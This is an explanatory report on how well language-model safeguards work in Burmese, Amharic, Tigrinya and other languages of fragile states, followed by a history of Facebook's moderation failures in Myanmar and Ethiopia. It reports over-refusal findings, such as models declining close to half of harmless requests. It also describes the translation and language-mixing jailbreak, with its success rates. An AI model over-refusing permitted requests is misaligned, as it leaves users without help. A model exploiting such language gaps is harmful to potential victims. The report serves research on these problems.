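# Safety coverage of language models in the languages of fragile and conflict-affected states

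## What does it mean for a model to be safe in a language, and which languages are at issue?

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and that a company then turns into an assistant. Most of the text is in English and a few other widely spoken languages. Most of the work to make assistants safe is also in those languages. This work includes teaching assistants to refuse requests for dangerous help and building classifiers that detect threats and hate speech. But people also ask these systems questions, and post on platforms that rely on them, in Burmese, Amharic, Hausa and many other languages. Some of these are spoken in countries that are at war or whose institutions barely function. Safety coverage is the extent to which protections designed for English still work in these languages.

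*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, defines a safe model as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. Usefulness matters as much as avoiding harm. A model that refused every request in Somali would be useless to a nurse, even though it would never help anyone build a bomb.

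### Refusing and detecting

After its first round of training, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do so in a later stage, called safety training. They first train the model on sample requests paired with the replies they want. Then people, or another model working from written principles, compare alternative replies, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers write requests designed to bring out harmful behaviour, and they use the failures to identify where the model needs more training.

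All of this requires examples and judgements from people. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that these have mostly been in English, and that most of the world's languages lack the large annotated datasets these methods rely on. A developer who wants refusals in Tigrinya is therefore largely relying on the model to apply what it learned in English.

Detection is a separate ability. A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category such as violence or fraud. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, both guard models, on ten African languages. An operator can use a guard model to block unsafe requests before they reach the assistant, or unsafe replies before they reach the user. Social media companies run similar classifiers on posts.

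A guard can catch harmful requests that the assistant fails to refuse, but this helps only if the guard handles the language better than the assistant does. If both learned to recognize harm mainly from English text, both can miss the same harmful sentence in Oromo.

### What a test counts

Researchers usually test safety by sending a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, in English and in other languages, and classifying the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests in each set that the model declines. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests in English minus the rate on the same requests in another language. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and giving a usable answer to a harmful one is called harmful compliance.

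Measuring refusals of both harmful and harmless requests helps show whether a model can tell them apart. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models from 2024 and found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten well-resourced languages to 43.9% in six poorly resourced ones. In the poorly resourced languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average, so they still distinguished the two kinds of request to some degree. *TukaBench* (2026), a test by Akinode and colleagues covering English and several African languages, found much more over-refusal. Models often declined close to half of the harmless requests, in English as well as in the African languages. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the models react to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the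 sentence. Over-refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how harmful the harmless requests sound.

Many replies in low-resource languages neither refuse the request nor comply with it, because the model drifts off topic, answers in the wrong language or produces something incoherent. *TukaBench* labels this unusable output "deflection". Azime and colleagues, who call it "incidental non-assistance", found that models often failed to respond properly to unsafe prompts for this reason, without refusing. Counting such replies as refusals makes a model look more careful than it is.

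Sorting thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades the replies of other models. Aziz and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and compared 600 of its verdicts with human ones, which matched 92.5% of the time. The judge more often mislabelled other replies as refusals than the reverse, so the real refusal rates were probably somewhat lower than the published ones. Some teams instead use a refusal detector, a small classifier that only identifies refusals. Azime and colleagues trained detectors for African languages that outperformed existing ones by 43.9% on average, which suggests that the older detectors suited these languages poorly.

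The wording of the requests matters too. The easiest test to build is a literal translation of an English list, whereas a localised prompt is rewritten for local speech, places and conflicts. *AfriGuard* used a language model (Grok 3) to invent scenarios for each country and write two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario, so that the setting stayed the same while the intent changed. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the requests. The content is local, but the requests were written in English and translated with Google Translate before reviewers corrected them, so they may still differ from what a person in Kano or Adama would type.

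One more term belongs to the study of causes inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Aziz and colleagues average the activations over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless prompts (μ_N), subtract, and scale the result to length one:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

This v is the harmfulness direction. The further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those of the harmful prompts. Researchers can use this to test whether a model represents a Burmese prompt as harmful even when it answers the prompt.

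### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. Aziz and colleagues classify a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, used as a proxy because developers rarely publish their training data. Amharic and Burmese are low-resource by this measure. Greek and Hebrew are medium-resource, though each has a fraction of Amharic's speakers.

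The cut-off is a convention. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses 0.1%, but applies it to a language's share of online content, as measured by a web survey, and notes that no definition is universally accepted. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong and colleagues, follows an older taxonomy based on how much raw and labelled data a language has. Under that taxonomy, close to 94% of the world's languages are low-resource, and together they have around 1.2 billion speakers.

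Resource labels vary between papers. Yong and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource, Aziz and colleagues class it as medium-resource, and Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, list it as low-resource in one of the experiments they summarise. An average for "low-resource languages" can therefore cover quite different sets of languages, so a result for a named language is more informative.

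None of these definitions requires a language to have few speakers. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), Nigatu and colleagues found that researchers use the term "low-resource" to mean a shortage of speakers, of devices that connect speakers to the internet, or of text in a form that software can collect. Quechua, in South America, has millions of speakers but lacks the material for good language software. *Lost in Translation* (2023) makes the same point about Fula, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but few datasets.

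### The countries and their languages

More than a billion people, about one in eight worldwide, live in countries that the World Bank has classed as fragile or conflict-affected, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility*. The Bank published a single list each year until July 2026, when it replaced it with two, according to the World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026). One covers violence and includes 24 countries where at least 20% of people live in districts or provinces with elevated deaths from conflict, based on data from June 2025 to May 2026. The other covers weak institutions and includes poorer countries that score below 3.0 on the Bank's rating of policy and governance. A country can be on both lists.

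The table takes its countries from the World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, the last to combine conflict and fragility before two separate lists replaced it. It named 21 countries and territories under conflict and 17 under institutional and social fragility. Some countries under different headings share a language, as Ethiopia and Eritrea do. Countries on the FY26 list may not appear on either of the new lists.

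Not every language on the list is short of text. People in Venezuela speak Spanish, and people in Iraq, Syria and Yemen mostly speak varieties of Arabic, whose standard written form has far more text available. The concern is with languages that have little data and are spoken in places with conflict or weak institutions. Speaker counts for the African languages other than Dinka come from *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) and include second-language speakers. For Burmese, Rohingya, Pashto and Dinka, the table gives only a rough order of magnitude.

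| Language | Countries on the 2026 list | Also spoken in | Speakers | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | Myanmar | Thailand | tens of millions | Burmese |
| Rohingya | Myanmar | Bangladesh | low millions | Arabic-based, Latin, Hanifi Rohingya |
| Pashto | Afghanistan | Pakistan | tens of millions | Arabic-based |
| Amharic | Ethiopia, Eritrea | | 57 million | Ge'ez |
| Oromo | Ethiopia, Somalia | Kenya | 37 million | Latin |
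| Tigrinya | Ethiopia, Eritrea | | 9 million | Ge'ez |
| Somali | Somalia, Ethiopia | Kenya, Djibouti | 22 million | Latin |
| Hausa | Nigeria, Cameroon | Ghana | 77 million | Latin, also Arabic-based (Ajami) |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Nigeria, Cameroon | Ghana | 121 million | Latin |
| Makhuwa | Mozambique | Tanzania | 7 million | Latin |
| Dinka | South Sudan | | low millions | Latin |

Even the more reliable speaker counts are uncertain. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) puts Somali at 25 million speakers, three million more than the table does. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) describes Oromo as the most widely spoken language in Ethiopia, but the table gives Amharic a larger total. This is probably because many Ethiopians learn Amharic as a second language.

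Most of these languages are spoken across borders, often in countries that are not on the list. A model that handles Somali badly serves Somali speakers poorly in Nairobi as well as in Mogadishu, and Rohingya speakers in the camps of Bangladesh depend on the same small supply of text as those still in Myanmar. The languages also vary between countries. *AfriSenti* (2023), a collection of African-language tweets, notes that Nigeria, Ghana and Cameroon have their own variations of Hausa, which is written in an Arabic-based script, Ajami, as well as in Latin script. A test of Nigerian Hausa in Latin script therefore doesn't cover the other variations or Ajami.

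Official status is a poor guide to what people speak. The official language is English in Nigeria and South Sudan and Portuguese in Mozambique, but people there conduct much of daily life in other languages, such as Hausa, Dinka and Makhuwa. Ethiopia has more than 80 languages. A company can truthfully advertise that its model supports a country's official language even if that leaves out most conversations there.

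### Who is at risk

Safety failures most directly affect users who ask an honest question and get a dangerous or false answer. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, recommended toxic local products when used in Hausa and presented them as safe for people. A test made up of malicious requests would miss such errors, because asking whether a product is safe is harmless. Corrections may not reach these users either. In experiments that Banerjee and colleagues summarise, factual corrections made to a model in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

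Other people are harmed as targets of hate speech and incitement, whether a person or a model wrote it, and many of them may never have used an assistant. Classifiers can protect them by detecting such text, but they need labelled examples to learn from. *AfriHate* (2025) found few hate-speech datasets for African languages, which number more than 2,000. Classifiers can also harm these communities by removing a plea for help or a report of an attack because it contains violent words.

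The third danger is that someone who wants forbidden help can translate the request into a language in which the model refuses less often, then translate the answer back. Yong and colleagues showed in 2023 that this worked on GPT-4 with languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Neither the attacker nor the victim needs any tie to the language, so the harm can occur anywhere. An attacker can pick any language in which the model gives competent help, so the one with the weakest safeguards sets the level of protection for everyone, including English speakers. Mixing languages within a sentence, which is ordinary speech in much of the world, can have a similar effect. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% in mixed wording.

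Whether a reply is good or bad can depend on whose safety is in question. A gibberish answer to a request for weapons advice leaves the would-be victim no worse off, but a gibberish answer about a feverish child leaves the mother who asked without the help she needs. *TukaBench* combines harmful and unusable answers into one failure rate, which suits the mother's question better than the weapons request.

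### How people reach the models

Safeguards also depend on how people get access to a model. Someone who uses a company's own chat app gets the model's safety training plus any guard the company runs. A downloadable model has only its safety training unless the person who installs it adds a guard, and further training can weaken that safety training. If an aid organisation builds an advice line on a commercial model, the advice line has the model's strengths and is weak in the same languages. On social platforms, the classifiers affect people who write or read posts, even if they never use a chatbot.

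There is little data on how many people in fragile states use each of these routes. Banerjee and colleagues write that people in the Global South often use models "off the shelf", with safety filters designed in English and checked on well-resourced languages. The World Bank's strategy for 2026 to 2030 lists digital infrastructure, energy and transport among the critical gaps in conflict-affected countries. Neither source gives the number of users, and without it nobody can convert a failure rate in Tigrinya into a number of people harmed. Poor connections presumably limit the number of direct users, but they do much less to protect someone who is being threatened online, since the people reading the threats may have phones even if the target doesn't.

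## How did Facebook's moderation fail in Myanmar and Ethiopia?

The best-documented safety failures in low-resource languages happened on Facebook, mostly before chatbots were widely used. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, relies on software and user reports to find posts that break its rules, and on paid reviewers to judge many of them. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, all three worked poorly in the local languages while soldiers and armed groups were using the site to turn people against ethnic minorities.

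### Myanmar comes online

In 2012 only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, and the price of a SIM card dropped from more than $200 to as little as $2, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people never used another site. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar heard that shopkeepers would set up a Facebook account for customers who bought a smartphone. The president, the army's commander-in-chief and the largest news outlets all published on Facebook, which made it look like a reliable source to people new to the internet.

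Activists and researchers began warning Facebook early. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met a Facebook vice president to describe the hate speech that had spread in Myanmar during clashes the year before between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. He referred her to colleagues, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. During 2014 a researcher named Matt Schissler gave the company specific examples, including a page whose name promised a genocide of Muslims. That July a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two people died in riots in Mandalay. The government asked an adviser to contact Facebook, but the adviser failed at first, and the government briefly blocked the site. When officials later began reporting posts, they had to translate them into English for the company. The Toda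 Peace Institute, a research organisation, counts at least five in-person briefings by Myanmar groups at Facebook's headquarters from 2014 onwards.

On 25 August 2017, Rohingya insurgents attacked police posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned whole villages. About 700,000 Rohingya fled. The UN mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and found enough evidence to try senior officers for genocide.

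In early September, while the operations continued, two versions of a chain message spread across the country on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were preparing major violence for 11 September, and the other gave Muslims the same warning about Buddhists. Local groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later told an interviewer that the company's systems had detected and removed incendiary messages that month. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

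In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that Facebook had been too slow to deal with hate and violence in places like Myanmar, and another executive told Reuters the same that August. In November Warofka (2018), writing for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, discussed a review the company had commissioned. The reviewers concluded that before 2018 Facebook wasn't doing enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

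### Inside the moderation system

Before Facebook could remove a hateful post in Burmese, someone had to report it or software had to find it, and then a reviewer had to understand it.

Reporting posts was hard because the menus were at first in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Even activists who knew the system struggled. They once reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation and that users had shared 229 times. Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the picture and not the comment above it. Facebook launched a Burmese version of the site in 2015, with an illustrated Burmese guide to its rules. But in June 2018 it wrote to the UN Human Rights Council's mission that it had only recently added the option to report Messenger content,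 so people who received the chain messages of September 2017 probably couldn't report them in the app.

Few of the people reviewing reports from Myanmar could read Burmese. In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who could, a contractor in Dublin, and a second started in early 2015. Other reports went to an outsourced team in Manila run by the consulting firm Accenture. A former member told Reuters that when the staff didn't understand the language of a suspected hate post, they said so and left it to Facebook to resolve. By 2016 Accenture had moved the operation to Kuala Lumpur, where it found Burmese speakers easier to recruit.

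The table compares the numbers of reviewers and users. Most figures are from Reuters. The 2014 user count is from the Toda Peace Institute, and the November 2018 figures are from Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*. Its user estimate covers social media in general.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | at least 1 million | at least 1 million |
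| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 18 million | about 180,000 |

The ratio worsened before it improved, because people joined Facebook faster than the company hired reviewers. Even the figure for late 2018 makes coverage look better than it was, since Facebook reviewed Burmese posts around the clock and only some of the 99 people would have been at work at any one time. Former reviewers said that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that they were trained to give users the benefit of the doubt. Facebook replied that it didn't require reviewers to get through a set number. Reviewers worked through a queue made up mostly of user reports and didn't search for hate speech themselves, so a post that nobody reported was likely to stay up.

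Facebook's software should have found some of those posts, but it processed Burmese poorly, partly because of the way fonts encode the script. In the last quarter of 2017, just after the worst of the killing, the software found only 13% of the hate speech the company removed in Myanmar. Users had reported the rest. The software's share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. These percentages count only removed posts, so the share could be high even if most hate speech stayed up. The number of posts was also small. Facebook reported 64,000 removals in Myanmar for the third quarter of 2018, and from this the Toda Peace Institute estimated that in late 2017 the software had found at most 2,000 to 3,000 posts a month.

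Reuters also tried Facebook's feature for translating Burmese posts into English. One post urged readers to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar, using a slur for the Rohingya and other Muslims. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The error shows how badly the translation software handled even a short, blunt sentence, though it doesn't prove that Facebook's hate speech detection would also have failed, since the company said that was a different system. A reviewer who relied on the translation would have seen no reason to remove the post.

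Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online in August 2018. Almost all were in Burmese, and some were six years old. Because the researchers were looking for such material, the total doesn't measure the share of hate speech that Facebook missed. But many of the posts called Muslims dogs or maggots or demanded their extermination. Facebook's rules already banned both, so in these cases it failed to enforce the rules it had.

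### The removal of "kalar"

Facebook also removed harmless posts. In May 2017 it began deleting posts that contained "kalar", an old Burmese word for people of Indian origin that nationalists had turned into an insult for Muslims. As Global Voices pointed out in *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017), the same letters begin *kalar pae*, the Burmese for chickpea or split pea. They also occur in a word for chair. Written Burmese doesn't regularly put spaces between words, so a filter that searches for those letters will also find them inside longer, harmless words.

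Dozens of users said that Facebook had temporarily barred them, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*. One of them, Aung Kaung Myat, couldn't post, like or share for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts that contained the slur. He had mentioned the slur without calling anyone by it, but the system didn't distinguish between the two. The episode also damaged the informal network of local volunteers that Facebook depended on to flag dangerous posts. Angry users blamed the volunteers for the policy, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*.

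More than a year later, Reuters still found posts on the site that used the same word in calls for murder. Facebook had punished people for writing about chickpeas but still missed the kind of post the policy was meant to stop. Removing harmless posts is the platform's equivalent of over-refusal in a chat model. A company can easily make this mistake if it rushes to fix a detection problem in a language few of its staff can read.

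### What UN investigators concluded

The UN mission tried Facebook's reporting system itself. A post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times, and several commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it didn't break the rules. The mission also emailed an official Facebook address and got no reply. The post came down several weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact at the company, but months afterwards the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating. This is one case, but few ordinary users could have been as persistent as a UN investigation or had a contact at Facebook.

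The UN Human Rights Council's mission said in its main 2018 report that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it said this had improved in the months before the report. In its detailed findings, the mission had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had significantly raised tension and helped create a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. It said independent researchers needed to examine thoroughly how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it did not conclude that the posts had caused particular killings. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide data on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

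In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, as recorded in Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). His statement is better known than the mission's written findings, which are more cautious, with good reason. Clashes in Rakhine State killed scores of people and displaced 140,000 in 2012, when almost nobody in the country was online. In 2017 soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing, and they didn't need Facebook posts to persuade them. The evidence that posts helped to start violence is better for the Mandalay riots and the chain messages, where ordinary people reacted to a particular rumour. Facebook may also have made the army's 2017 campaign acceptable to the rest of the population, but that is much harder to measure.

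Later evidence made the army's own use of Facebook clearer. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares evidence for criminal trials, analysed 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). It found 10,485 items of hate speech on them, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). The posting continued while soldiers were burning villages. Most of the pages had no visible connection to the military, and some appeared to be about celebrities and popular culture. But they often shared creators, administrators or editors, and they posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. Dawn reported that they also regularly posted from IP addresses the military used.

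Facebook had already removed all 43 pages in August 2018, 37 of them for hiding who was behind them, so the study can't show how much of the country's anti-Rohingya content came from the army. It complicates the explanation that Facebook failed because it couldn't read Burmese. Someone who doesn't know Burmese can still notice that dozens of supposedly unrelated pages have the same administrators and post from the same addresses, and Facebook had that information all along. More Burmese-speaking reviewers would have helped with individual posts, but the company could have done much of the work of finding the network without them.

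Schissler, who had warned the company in 2014, has since argued that nearly all analysis of Myanmar looks only at content that presents the Rohingya in a negative light, and that this narrow version of the case has become a template for thinking about other technologies, including AI. This matters because a classifier that looks for slurs could have passed both chain messages, each of which told its readers that they were in danger and should get ready to resist.

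### Facebook in Myanmar in 2025 and 2026

Facebook had far more staff and better software by the time of the next detailed test. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026. It tested moderation only on Facebook, where it had found 232 posts with what it calls actionable hate speech, meaning speech that international human rights law allows or requires governments to restrict. The group identified these posts using a UN framework that considers the context, the speaker's influence and intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. Facebook's rules ban more speech than this standard covers, so the posts should generally have broken them too.

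The group watched each post for a month without doing anything. It then reported the posts that were still public, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar that had no visible link to the group, and appealed every time Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still public |
|---|---|---|
| One month of observation | 132 | 100 |
| After reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

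57% of the posts disappeared before the group reported anything, and 36% were still public at the end. Facebook accepted three of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other eight. Appeals worked better than reports, which suggests that the first decisions may not have been careful. Facebook usually took four days to decide a report and six and a half to decide an appeal. By then, most of the people likely to see a post would have seen it.

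Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group submitted them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Accepted reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may have automatically rejected reports at a deadline without assessing them. It can't prove this, and Facebook may process decisions in batches, though batching alone wouldn't explain why only the rejections had regular timing.

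The group found its posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations, so they aren't a representative sample of hate speech in Myanmar. Facebook shows the same notice whether the company or the author removed a post, so moderation removed at most 57% of the posts in that first month. The 100 posts that the group reported had already stayed up for a month, so they were probably harder cases than average, and a newer post might have a better chance of removal than three in 100.

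The group also reported the most dangerous posts immediately, for safety, and left them out of the study. All of these incited imminent physical harm, as did only about 1% of the 232 posts that remained. Three-quarters of the 232 contained slurs or mocked a group's identity, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals, terrorists or a security threat. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The results therefore mainly cover abuse that requires some knowledge of the country to recognise, and they provide little evidence of how Facebook handles open calls to kill.

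The study's most important gap on the question of language is that nobody put 232 similar English posts through the same steps for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether Burmese users get worse moderation than English-speaking ones or whether Facebook now treats everyone this way.

That second possibility is serious because Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes" and concentrate its automated systems on illegal content and the most severe violations. Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's published global figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

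| Type of content | Removals, late 2024 | Removals, late 2025 | Found proactively, late 2024 | Found proactively, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million | 98% | 71–81% |
| Hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million | 95% | 66–74% |

Multiplying the columns shows that the drop came from hateful conduct that Facebook found by itself, where removals fell from about 11.6 million to between 1.7 and 1.9 million. Removals that followed user reports stayed roughly level, at around 0.6 million before and between 0.7 and 0.9 million after. Meta cut back its own searching, and user reports did not make up the difference. Facebook would presumably have been wrong to delete some of the posts that now stay up, like those about chickpeas, but the figures don't show how many.

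Human Rights Myanmar doesn't claim that the change caused its results. It began monitoring after the announcement, so it has no earlier measurement to compare with, and Meta still publishes these figures only globally, eight years after the UN mission called for data by country. But the change is a risk for Myanmar. If Facebook searches less for hate speech, it depends more on users to report it, and in this study reporting achieved very little.

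### Ethiopia

When war broke out in Ethiopia, Facebook already had the experience of Myanmar and an earlier warning from Ethiopia itself. In 2020 an assassin killed Hachalu Hundessa, a singer who campaigned for better treatment of the Oromo, and at least 150 people died in the riots that followed. According to an account quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, incitement on Facebook "supercharged" the riots, which pushed the company to translate its rules into Amharic and Oromo for the first time. But Media Matters, a US media watchdog, reported that Facebook still had no version of the rules in an Ethiopian language in September 2021.

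On 4 November 2020 fighting began between Ethiopia's federal government and the forces of Tigray, a northern region where most people speak Tigrinya. It later spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's role comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US authorities in 2021. Rest of World reported that in 2020 the company acknowledged internally that it couldn't moderate Amharic adequately. An internal audit that year found no automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages, according to VICE's reporting, which Media Matters cites. In another internal document from 2020, which Amnesty International (2023) quotes, staff warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" to stop harmful content in Ethiopia.

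Facebook knew that Ethiopia was dangerous. It placed the country in its highest priority tier for places at risk of conflict, according to CNN, and in March 2021 a Facebook team circulated a report on armed groups using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities. Executives could say that they had been slow to understand what was happening in Myanmar, but in Ethiopia the company's own staff had described both the danger and the lack of language skills. CNN found that Facebook still failed to add enough staff or language resources in many at-risk countries.

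There is less information about Tigrinya. A study summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre used the same leaked documents to show that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of the roughly 100 languages spoken in Ethiopia. These were presumably Amharic and Oromo, which would leave Tigrinya, the main language of the region where the war began, without support. To learn what moderating such a war would require, the researchers had seven experts, who between them knew Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, label 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million on X (formerly Twitter) over four months. The researchers concluded that moderators need to understand cultural practices and the wider social context as well as the language. Labelling of this quality is slow, and 340 posts are very few compared with what people write during a war.

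In an Amharic post from August 2021, a Facebook user called the Qimant, a small minority in the Amhara region, "snitches" who supported the other side, and singled out those living in the town of Aykel, according to Mail & Guardian's *Facebook fails to curb the spread of hate speech in Ethiopia* (2021). "Snitches" is a mild insult in most settings, so a reviewer could see the danger only by knowing who the Qimant were and what an accusation of helping the enemy could mean for them at that point in the war.

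User reports failed in Ethiopia too. In the autumn of 2021, Facebook users circulated posts about Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor. His son Abrham repeatedly reported the posts to try to get them removed. Amnesty International recounts that attackers killed the professor outside his home on 3 November, a few weeks after the posts appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the attackers acted on the posts, but Facebook had received clear warnings from his son. Abrham later joined a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya.

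In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested whether Facebook would detect hate speech in Amharic. It took 12 of the worst examples from Facebook, with equal numbers directed at the Amhara, the Oromo and Tigrayans, and submitted them as advertisements. Facebook approved all 12, but the group never let them run. When Global Witness informed Meta, the company said it should not have approved them. A week later the group submitted two more advertisements with blatant hate speech in Amharic, and Facebook approved those too, according to PBS. Facebook had also approved hate speech in an earlier test with advertisements for Myanmar.

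Fourteen hand-picked texts are too few to give a detection rate, and Facebook may screen advertisements differently from ordinary posts. All of the texts were in Amharic, so the test did not measure detection in Oromo or Tigrinya, even though some of the texts attacked speakers of those languages. But the examples should have been unusually easy to catch, because people had already reported all of the first 12 to Facebook, and the company had removed most of them. A system that compared new text with posts Facebook had already deleted would have stopped the majority without needing to interpret the Amharic.

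Meta replied that it had "invested heavily in safety measures in Ethiopia". According to the NZ Herald, it said it had hired more staff with local expertise and improved its ability to catch hateful content in the most widely spoken languages, including Amharic, and that both people and machines make mistakes. Meta may well have made this investment. By late 2018 Facebook had also hired many more reviewers for Myanmar, and its software was finding a larger share of the content it removed. But the statement doesn't include figures for how much Amharic hate speech Meta caught or missed, so outsiders can't tell how much the spending achieved.

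### What carries over to chat models

Developers of chat models need speakers of a language for safety training and testing, just as Facebook needed people who could read Burmese to judge posts. If a company has only one or two such people, its safety work in that language will be limited, however good its methods are in English. Keyword errors also carry over to chat models, since alarming words may trigger much of their over-refusal. Meta has also begun to use language models in moderation, so a model's weakness in Amharic can weaken the platform's moderation in that language.

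Other parts of Facebook's failure don't apply to chat models. Facebook chooses which posts to show people, and this can do harm even if its reviewers make no mistakes. In *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, Irving argued in 2018 that removing accounts and improving reports wouldn't be enough while the site's algorithms promoted hateful content. The evidence from Myanmar on this point is thin. Human Rights Myanmar found that new accounts quickly received recommendations for discriminatory posts after searching for related material, but it gave up trying to measure the effect because the platforms released too little data. A chat model has no such feed. It replies to one person, and others see the reply only if that person shares it. The model could still help people like the operators of the army's 43 pages write more posts.

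A model can also refuse before the harmful text exists, whereas a platform usually publishes a post first and removes it later, if at all. Refusing early avoids the delays that made Facebook's reporting system so ineffective. But nobody else sees a conversation with a chatbot. In Myanmar, hateful posts were public, so activists and journalists could find them and embarrass the company into acting. A person who gets a chatbot's help with an attack has no reason to report the answer.

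Chat models are easier for outsiders to test than Facebook's moderation was. Human Rights Myanmar couldn't tell why a post had disappeared, and Global Witness had to submit advertisements to test Facebook's detection. Anyone with access to a chat model can send it the same request in English and Burmese and compare the replies, as often as they like, without exposing anyone else to them.

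## Why is there so little data for Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya?

To be safe in a language, a model needs raw text to learn the language and translated sentence pairs to connect it to English. Classifiers also need labelled examples of hate and other harm, and assistants need examples of good refusals. Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya are short of all these kinds of data, and collecting more of one kind does little to make up for a lack of the others. For example, more Tigrinya news would not teach a model to refuse a request for help with an attack.

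### How much text there is

Burchell and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest public collections of web text in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. They extracted it from copies of the web that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive made between 2012 and 2023. The table compares the three languages with English and Vietnamese, a mid-sized language.

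| | English | Vietnamese | Burmese | Amharic | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents | 4.4 billion | 101 million | 1.4 million | 296,000 | 65,000 |
| Words | 2.9 trillion | 83 billion | 453 million | 196 million | 37 million |
| Characters | 17 trillion | 380 billion | 5.8 billion | 1.0 billion | 182 million |
| Sentence pairs with English | not applicable | 19 million | none listed | none listed | none listed |

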